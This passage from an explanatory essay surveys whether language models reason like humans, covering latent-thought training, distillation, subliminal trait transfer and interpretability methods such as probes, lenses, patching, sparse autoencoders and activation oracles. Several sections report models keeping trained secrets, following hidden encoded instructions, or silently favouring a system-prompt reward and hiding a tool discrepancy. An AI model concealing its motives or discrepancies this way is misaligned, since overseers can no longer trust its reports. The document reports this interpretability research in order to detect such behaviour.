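Few of the critics dispute the third point, but several dispute how much follows from it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that GPTs are predictors and asks whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *via* predicting it. We could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict the words of someone reasoning through it step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take, which help the model for the same reason they help people.

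Christiano also doubts that we can infer much about a system from the difficulty of a task it does imperfectly. In a game of rock paper scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A player who ignores the encrypted move and wins a third of the time is not impressive. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, similarly objects that we learn very little about how people think from the fact that they would like to predict lottery numbers. A system with limited resources will put them where they improve its predictions most. When a writer makes systematic errors, the most efficient way to predict them may well be to imitate the process that causes them.

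A commenter who reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* later pointed out that the post argues only that "the training task is a prediction task", which is a different claim from "the model is a predictor". Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise separates the task that shapes a system from the algorithm the system ends up with. The reviewer added that developers now also train models on synthetic data and human feedback, so the limits of a model trained purely on human text are becoming less relevant in practice.

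Yudkowsky is right that human ability is not a ceiling for models, but the critics are right that his argument doesn't show how models work. Training rewards a model for reproducing a writer's reasoning when that is the easiest way to predict the text, and for using a shortcut when the shortcut is easier. When both are too difficult, the model spreads its probability over several continuations and incurs a higher loss.

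### The thoughts that writers leave out

Most of the text that models learn from in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, contains the results of thinking but little of the thinking. For example, a mathematician may fill pages with failed attempts and then publish a ten-line proof. If the missing steps make the text easier to predict, a model might learn to supply them.

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained a model to do this. After each token of ordinary web text, the model generates several short thoughts. It then predicts the next few tokens with each thought in view, and a small added network decides how much weight to give to the thought. A thought earns a reward of

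log(probability of the real continuation with this thought) − log(average probability over all the thoughts tried)

If one thought gives the real continuation a probability of 20% and another gives it 5%, the average is 12.5%. The first thought's reward is log(0.20/0.125), or about 0.47, so training makes thoughts like it more likely. The second thought's reward is negative, but the researchers found that training was more stable when they ignored negative rewards.

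Zelikman and colleagues applied the method to Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The model was not trained on the test tasks, but its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The thoughts helped most with tokens that were hard to predict, and longer thoughts helped more. Thoughts help real models because they break a difficult computation into smaller steps, though Zelikman and colleagues note that a perfect predictor would gain nothing from them.

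Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. To recover that process, they asked GPT-4o-mini to write the background knowledge and reasoning behind each passage in a collection of mathematical web pages. They then trained TinyLlama, a weaker model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the passages together with what GPT-4o-mini wrote. All the models in the comparison had the same training budget of 8 billion tokens. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

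| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| More pages, with no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| The original pages, rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original pages, with separate thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The thoughts helped more than a much larger amount of real text. Some of the benefit presumably comes from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge, but GPT-4o-mini also produced the rewritten pages, which helped less.

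Ruan and colleagues also had the small model write its own thoughts, after a short period of training on GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage X it produces four candidate thoughts Z and chooses one at random, with chances in proportion to

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

The numerator is large if the thought is plausible on its own and makes the passage likely. The denominator is the probability that the model would propose the thought after seeing the passage, so dividing by it keeps a thought from being chosen only because the model proposes it often. The researchers then trained a new model on the chosen thoughts and repeated the process. Performance improved over at least three rounds.

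Later methods train with thoughts in different ways. *RLP* (2025) rewards a thought for how much it raises the probability of the actual next token, compared with a prediction made without thinking. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) adds a train of thought after each document, written by a model that has already seen the whole text. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) gradually trains the model to return to ordinary prediction without thought tokens, so if the benefit of thinking survives, an observer again sees only the answers.

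None of these methods checks a thought against what the writer was thinking, because nobody has a record of that. GPT-4o-mini's thoughts stand in for human ones. A thought counts as useful if it makes the text more predictable, and many different thoughts could do this, just as Fermat's trick and trial division both lead to 89 and 97. The experiments are evidence that some kind of reasoning helps predict human text, but the writer's reasoning may have been quite different.

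### Copying a model from its text

Researchers can train one language model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, and see what carries over. This is a form of distillation.

Early results were discouraging. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters initially judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but tests of specific abilities showed that they had closed little or none of the performance gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the conversations hardly covered. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding conversations. These models had learned mostly from finished answers and were much weaker than today's, so the result is now mainly of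 historical interest.

Written reasoning transferred much better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, so that it had to discover its own way of reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 problems with reasoning from a Gemini model, which raised its score on the same competition from 26.7% to 50%.

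A thousand examples are too few to determine a general method of solving problems from scratch, just as 1,000 answers are too few to determine a function of 20 bits. Pretraining must already have given the student most of the mathematics, along with the assumptions that the examples could not supply. The examples taught it to use what it knew at greater length.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) combined distillation with the search for missing thoughts. A teacher model inserted thoughts into web pages, and Llama-3-8B learned to produce both the pages and the thoughts. Its average score on five reasoning benchmarks rose from 4.8% to 22.2%, compared with 10% after training on the same number of tokens of plain text. The score reached 33.9% after a further stage that rewarded the model when its own thoughts led to a good continuation.

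The same teacher could make an already good student worse. Qwen3-8B solved 90.7% of the GSM8K problems before this training and only 63.9% after imitating the inserted thoughts. Training on plain text reduced its score less, to 82.2%. The model recovered to 89.1% once Tan and colleagues began rewarding useful thoughts.

A student model that writes the same kind of reasoning as its teacher has copied only the written part of the process. If the student has half as many layers, it can't perform the internal computation in exactly the same way. The written steps also may not accurately describe the teacher's reasoning.

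### Traits that pass through numbers

What a student can learn from a teacher's outputs also depends on how similar the two models are. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained the student, a second copy of the original model, on them. The student chose the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A human reader would find nothing about owls in the lists. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

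Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + d, where d is a small change. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each parameter. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. To see whether this change points the same way as d, multiply the two:

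d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If their outputs differ at all, the student moves at least partly towards the teacher. A change that made the teacher prefer owls can therefore carry over to the student through a list of numbers. The calculation no longer applies if the student starts from unrelated parameters.

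The theorem doesn't fully explain the experiments. They involve many training steps, and in the owl case the teacher had the same parameters as the student and differed only in its instructions. Nature Asia, reporting on the 2026 *Nature* version, notes that the mechanism remains unclear and that traits such as a favourite animal are very simple.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile in open models. LoRA is a training method that uses little compute, leaving a model's original weights unchanged and adding a correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can have. A preference for cats passed most strongly to Qwen2.5-7B at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened above and below the best rank for each preference, and it disappeared when the researchers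 trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the prompt. With a rank of 32, a student trained by a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, which introduce the model as Qwen. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for an untrained model. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect for cats and eagles. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes its models, so it is uncertain whether LoRA also explains the original results with GPT models.

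Even a fragile effect shows that outputs can contain information about their source that a reader cannot see and that only a closely related model can use. How much a file of answers reveals about a reasoner therefore depends on who or what is reading it.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Researchers can also ask a model to explain its answers, which may narrow down the possibilities faster than collecting more answers. One test of an explanation is counterfactual simulatability, which is whether people who have read a model's explanation of one answer can predict its answers to related questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to also answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation was misleading,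 even though the first answer was correct.

Chen and colleagues measured how often such predictions were correct for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on questions that required several facts and on comparisons of the quality of two texts. The explanations were often of little help in predicting the models' other answers, and the ones that people found convincing were not reliably more helpful. Training a model to give explanations that people like would therefore not necessarily make it more predictable. These models are from 2023, and the figures may be quite different for current ones.

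An explanation could also pass this test and still be wrong about the process. Suppose a model's explanation for the answer 49 is that it added 4 and 17, doubled the sum and added 7. A reader would correctly predict that the answer will be 51 if the 7 becomes a 9, even if the model actually combines the last digit with a rough estimate.

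## What methods look inside a model, and what does each one show?

A model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". A researcher who wants to know whether it worked out "spider" first can record every number the network computed, but those numbers are hard to interpret. The methods for interpreting them differ in how strong a claim they support.

| Claim | In the spider example | Main methods |
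|---|---|---|
| Information is present | "Spider" can be read from the activations | Probes, lenses |
| Information is used | Changing "spider" to "ant" changes the answer | Ablation, steering, activation patching |
| A set of components explains the output | A list of parts and connections leads from the words to "8" | Sparse autoencoders, transcoders, attribution graphs |

### Probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation h and turns it into a probability:

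p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To build a probe for "spider", a researcher collects activations from sentences that imply a spider without naming it, and from sentences about other animals. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the first group and low for the second. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain something that separates the two groups.

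A probe can correctly pick out sentences about spiders even if the model never identified the animal. If all those sentences mention webs, for example, the probe could simply detect the word "webs". Varying the clues makes this less likely. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, adds another risk because it can learn to solve the task itself from simpler information in the activation.

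In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe has memorised its labels instead of reading them from the model. The researcher randomly assigns each word a label, such as A or B, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the model's training would teach it these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a flexible probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one, while a linear probe scores 92% and 55%. The linear probe is better evidence about the model, even though it scores lower on the real task.

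Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, used another control, a network with random parameters. They trained GPT-2, a 12-layer model from 2019, to find the *k*-th smallest of 16 numbers. Their hypothesis was that it first picks out the *k* smallest and then selects the largest of those. The probe looked at the attention weights at the last token and had to recover both steps. Its score was

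(F − F_random) / (1 − F_random)

where F measures how well the probe did on the trained model and F_random how well it did on the random network. A score of 0 means that the trained model's attention was no more informative than the random network's, and 1 means perfect recovery. For the fifth-smallest number, the probe scored 0.88 on each step. On GPT-2 before it had learned the task, the scores were 0.24 and 0.14. The first step was readable from the early layers, but the second only from about layer 10.

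Hou and colleagues also removed attention heads to see whether the model needed them. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the 10% that focused most on numbers of a particular size rank, but changed little when they removed the 40% that focused most on particular positions in the list. So the model uses the heads that the probe relies on. But any way of finding the fifth-smallest number has to take size into account, so this doesn't show that the model follows the two steps.

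The probe did less well on LLaMA, a larger model, when the task was to judge a claim from a list of facts and rules. As the list grew from 4 statements to 24, the probe's score for identifying the useful statements fell from 0.45 to 0.09, but the model's accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. In this case, the model may have been selecting statements in a way that the probe missed, perhaps because the researchers had averaged the attention weights over all heads.

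### Reading activations as words

A probe can detect only what the researcher chose to test for. A lens instead converts an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary.

The simplest is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. At the end of a normal forward pass, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives a score for every token. The logit lens does the same to the vector h_l at an earlier layer *l*:

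logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. It works fairly well in layers near the output, but earlier layers may represent the same concept in a different direction.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. In this case, each entry gives how much one number in the final vector changes when one number in h_l changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables:

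J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions *t*, and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and at the top of the network the first stood for "spider" and the second for "eight", but the layers above *l* swapped them. An activation of (0, 3) at layer *l* would then mean "spider", but the logit lens would read it as "eight". The J-lens would give "spider", because the Jacobian J_l applies the same swap and turns (0, 3) into (3, 0).

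Real layers are not linear, so J_l is only an approximation. Averaging also removes effects specific to one context and keeps the words that an activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, now or later. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, shows why later words matter with the example of a model that reads "Michael Jordan" and recalls basketball. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, so the logit lens may miss it, but it could easily come up a few words later.

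The tuned lens, an older alternative, trains a separate translation for each layer to predict the model's final output. This makes it good at guessing the answer but bad at showing the steps before it. For one question with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, on a scale where the last layer is 100. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments before layer 58. Nanda's explanation is that the tuned lens learns everything that usually accompanies an activation, including results that only later layers compute. The Jacobian measures only the effect of a tiny change in the activation, so it picks up little of the later reasoning.

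Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known hidden steps. The J-lens found the steps most reliably on all six, though on two it only slightly outperformed the logit lens. *J-Space* (2026), an independent article, reports a similar result on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

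The J-lens is also cheap. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 short texts, but ten were enough to beat the other lenses. It has several limitations:

- It can only name concepts that are a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it has no entry, and "prompt injection" shows up as two unrelated words. Gurnee and colleagues extended the method to about 12,700 common words by averaging the activations just before each word, but this version has some of the tuned lens's faults.
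- It gives a list without any structure. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are connected.
- In roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens can't read it.
- According to Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, it mainly picks up a few concepts that the model is likely to express soon, so it may miss those needed much later.

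Attempts to repeat the findings have had mixed results. Nanda's group reproduced several of them on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at every layer of the smallest GPT-2 and at all but one layer of the next size up. The main test was next-token prediction, and the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at this in Anthropic's own tests, so the result is weaker evidence against it than it seems. However, the J-lens also did worse at predicting the few tokens after that, which it should be good at. The author describes themselves as a beginner and tested only two small, old models, so the method may work better on large ones. Nanda expects the J-lens to produce false positives and considers it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

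### Changing activations

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change it and see what happens to the output. Suppose v is the direction in activation space that a probe or lens associates with "spider". Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along v, and steering adds more of it:

ablation: h → h − (h · v / |v|²) v
steering: h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Researchers can also ablate a whole component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zero or with its average. If this changes the answer, the component mattered, but this may only be because the intervention disrupted the network in general. A strong enough push in any direction will do that, so a good experiment also tests a random direction of the same size.

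Activation patching avoids some of this trouble by using activations that the model itself produced. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as

"The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" (8)
"The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is" (6)

The researcher runs both and then runs the honey prompt again, replacing the activation at one place with the activation from the same place in the webs run. Let D be the model's score for "8" minus its score for "6". The share of the effect recovered is

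(D_patched − D_honey) / (D_webs − D_honey)

The numbers in this example are invented. D is 4.0 for the webs prompt and −2.0 for the honey prompt, a difference of 6.0.

| Activation replaced in the honey run | D | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 0% |
| At "honey", layer 20 | 2.5 | 75% |
| At "is", layer 20 | −1.4 | 10% |
| At "honey", layer 40 | −1.7 | 5% |
| At "is", layer 40 | 3.4 | 90% |

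For example, the share in the second row is (2.5 + 2.0) / 6.0 = 75%. At layer 20, most of what distinguishes the two prompts is still at the position of "honey". By layer 40 it has reached "is", so some attention heads between those layers must have moved it. The shares add up to more than 100% because the same information passes through several places.

The activation that was moved could have carried "spider", "eight", or just "webs", and the table doesn't show which. A different donor prompt can narrow this down. If an activation from "The name of the animal that spins webs is" also pushes the answer towards 8, it probably carried the animal and not the number. This is not certain, because models often recall facts about something before the prompt specifies which ones are needed. In Nanda's example, the model recalls both basketball and Chicago at the word "Jordan".

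Patching can also miss components that back each other up. Suppose two attention heads both bring "spider" to the last position, and either one is enough. Replacing one head's output in the webs run with its output from the honey run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies "spider". A researcher who patches each head separately might conclude that neither matters. Patching both at once would show that they do, but there are far too many combinations of components to test them all.

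Even single patches are expensive, since each requires its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates them all together from the gradient of D, which measures how sensitive D is to each number in the network:

change in D ≈ (h_webs − h_honey) · ∂D/∂h

This is quick, but it assumes that a large change has the same effect, in proportion, as a tiny one.

### Readable but not used

Researchers can use the J-lens to swap one concept for another. They measure how much an activation contains of two lens directions, such as "Spanish" and "French", and swap the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French" ends up with 1 of "Spanish" and 5 of "French", and the rest of the activation stays the same.

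Gurnee and colleagues used this swap to test whether a model uses information that is present in it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short Spanish passages that never mention the language, along with four kinds of task, and applied the swap at the question's tokens each time.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Reason from the language: | | |
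| – a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| – the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| – the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks, so its readings alone gave the same evidence that "Spanish" mattered in each. Yet across eight passages, the swap changed the answer in nearly every trial when the model had to name the language or reason from it, and had little effect on the other two tasks.

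In the last task, the model still detected the change of language after the swap. This suggests that it wasn't comparing each sentence with the "Spanish" that the lens displays. If it had been, the swap should have made the French sentence fit in and the Spanish ones stand out, or at least interfered with the task.

The experiment shows that the model doesn't need this representation of Spanish to continue the text in Spanish, but it doesn't show that the model can do so without any representation of the language. The model may get the language from other directions at the same tokens, or from the passage itself, since the swap affected only the question, and attention heads could still read the Spanish words before it. Eight passages is also a small sample.

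A second experiment found the reverse case, in which the model used information that the lens did not show. The researchers gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the text, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have had some measure of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping any number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The pattern held across eleven passages.

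Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models use a small set of representations for reporting and flexible reasoning, while more routine processing bypasses them. They also ran a broader test, removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers. Even the heaviest version barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment or finding an answer in a text, but it seriously impaired translation, summarising, analogies and two-hop questions. The division is not always intuitive, and the researchers can't yet predict whether a new task will depend on these representations.

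### From single concepts to a whole computation

To explain how a model gets from the prompt to "8", a researcher needs to identify the components that together produce the answer, not just know that the model uses "spider". Researchers can sometimes do this in detail for small networks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes a network trained on a symbolic task of finding a route through a tree. In each layer, attention heads move the search up the tree by one level.

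Large language models are hard to interpret, partly because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things and one concept may involve many neurons. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions. This works because only a few concepts are active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions, called features. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and then rebuilds h from them:

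f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)
ĥ = W_d f + b_d
loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each fᵢ is either zero or a positive strength. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the copy ĥ, and the second penalises using many features. No one specifies the features in advance. Researchers, or another language model, label each feature afterwards from the texts that activate it most strongly.

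In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Losing the rest can make a model's predictions much worse. The same year, OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features, and the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

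Variance is only a rough guide to importance. Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representations of various concepts into a part that a few J-lens directions could express, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice. Using the small part alone put the replacement among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large part. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could therefore capture most of the variance and still miss what matters for a particular task, or capture what matters while missing most of the variance.

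An SAE describes activations at one place but not how the model computes them. A transcoder is similar, except that it takes the *input* of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's *output*. Researchers can replace the feed-forward blocks with transcoders to get a model whose steps consist of labelled features. From this model, they can draw an attribution graph for a prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and each connection shows how much one node contributes to another.

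Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output "8" receives a total input of 4.0 in the graph for the spider sentence. Of this, 1.9 comes from a "spider" feature, 1.1 from a "legs" feature, 0.4 directly from the word "webs", and 0.6 from an error node, which stands for what the transcoders failed to reproduce. Tracing the "spider" feature back to "spins" and "webs" would reveal the first step of the reasoning. The direct input from "webs" would be a shortcut that operates alongside that reasoning, and the error node would leave 15% of the input unexplained.

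Anthropic applied this method to its own models in two papers in March 2025. Without error nodes, the replacement model matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of the prompts. Error nodes make the two models match exactly by adding back the missing part, but they don't explain it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they can show that a head carried "spider" to the last word, but not why the head attended to "spider".

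The researchers therefore treated the graphs as hypotheses and tested them by changing features in the original model. Passing such a test supports a graph but doesn't rule out other explanations that fit equally well.

### Asking another model to read the activations

Lenses and SAEs produce lists that people have to interpret. A newer approach trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

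Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about the activations of another model. They insert an activation v into the oracle's own residual stream h, at a placeholder token in the question:

h → h + |h| · v / |v|

The fraction scales v to the same size as h. The oracle then answers a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" It was trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some were about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others involved predicting the words before or after the activation.

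The researchers tested the oracles on models that another team, Cywiński and colleagues, had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word without saying it. The oracles named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside a model. On another test, in which a model followed hidden encoded instructions, the oracles scored 59%, compared with 52%. These are real improvements, since the secrets never appeared in the text that the models were reading. But the oracles still failed to name the word in about four cases out of five, so they are not reliable enough to use alone.

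*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out a further problem with testing activation oracles. An oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer the question from that text. This would be a serious flaw in a study of multi-step reasoning, because the oracle could report a step that the original model never took. For example, given an activation that contains only "the animal that spins webs", the oracle could infer that the animal is a spider. A probe that learns the task has the same problem, but an oracle can infer far more because it is a full language model.

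Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, don't need questions with known answers. One model turns an activation h into a short text, and a second model tries to rebuild h from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for getting close. The researchers measure success as

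share of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ the average one. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. Both models first practise on summaries written by Claude, which brings them to 0.3–0.4, and further training raises this to 0.6–0.8.

Training rewards the two models for rebuilding the activation, whether or not the text is true. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made little difference to the rebuilt activations, which suggests that the models had not developed a private code. Invented details are a bigger problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the input text at a "substantial rate", which did not fall with training. One description of a couplet quoted an introductory line that did not exist. Claims were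 more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The researchers could only check claims about the text, because there is no direct way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

The researchers could test some of these claims by intervening on the model. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often. The original preference for even numbers was fragile and did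 not appear in the public version of the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned NLAs into question-answering oracles. Rewording the questions shifted the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. The oracles invented things too. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one produced an unrelated story about choosing a memorable brand name. The researchers consider unprompted descriptions somewhat better evidence, because a question suggests what kind of answer to make up. NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and describing one activation takes about 500 tokens.

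Researchers use these descriptions to find hypotheses to test with other methods. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

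## How does a model combine two facts without writing anything down?

Two-hop questions are a good test for these methods. If the methods find "spider" in a model's activations as it completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must have inferred it from the description, because the prompt doesn't contain the word.

In the usual account, earlier layers find the bridge entity, attention heads carry it to the end of the question, and later layers look up the fact about it, which here is "8". *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) measured these stages in six open models, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The table applies the paper's averages for one of the models, the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, to the spider sentence.

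| Average layer | Position | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | "webs" | "Spider" becomes readable |
| 15 | "is" | Information arrives from the position of "webs" |
| 17 | "is" | "Eight" becomes readable |
| 33 | "is" | A feed-forward block strongly promotes "eight" as the next word |

On these figures, the model has the answer less than halfway up the network and turns it into a prediction much later.

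Biran and colleagues read the activations with a method called Patchscopes. They used a prompt that lists several names, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder. They ran the model on this prompt, replacing the placeholder's activation with one from the original question. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, they counted the activation as containing John Lennon. Among the questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, this method found the bridge entity in 49% and the answer in 71%. Some of the misses are probably failures of the method, but the model may also have answered some questions without using the bridge entity.

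### A first hop that comes too late

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) reported the first broad evidence for the two stages slightly earlier, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They tested three LLaMA 2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, the researchers compared this prompt with one about "Thriller", a song by a different singer. The logit lens showed a stronger signal for Stevie Wonder with the "Superstition" prompt in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. To test the second hop, they changed the activations to strengthen that signal. This brought the model's predictions closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

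The results varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of types, both effects occurred more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. These tests only show that the predictions moved in the right direction, so the two-step route could exist in a model and still have little influence on its final answer.

To find where this route fails, Biran and colleagues collected questions that a model got wrong even though it answered both halves correctly when they were asked separately. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 11.9 on average in these failures, compared with layer 8.9 when the model succeeded. Yet information moved to the last position earlier, at layer 7.5 instead of 10.2. In the spider sentence, this would mean that attention heads read from "webs" before "spider" was there. If "spider" does reach the last position,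 it may arrive after the layers that could have supplied the number of legs.

In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier, so a late first hop can't explain every failure.

The researchers then tried giving the models more layers to work with, using a technique they call back-patching. They took an activation from a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. If "spider" first appears at layer 20, for example, back-patching it into layer 8 lets layers 8 to 20 process it. Depending on the model and the position, this produced the correct answer for 32–66% of the questions the model had got wrong.

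That figure counts a question as repaired if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so some successes may be luck. Nobody knew in advance which combination to use, either. Still, the same parameters often gave the right answer when they received the bridge entity earlier, which suggests that the model stored the knowledge but had too few suitable layers left to use it.

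### Replacing the bridge entity

Two later studies of Anthropic's models tested more directly whether the bridge entity affects the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew an attribution graph for an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of whichever state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin".

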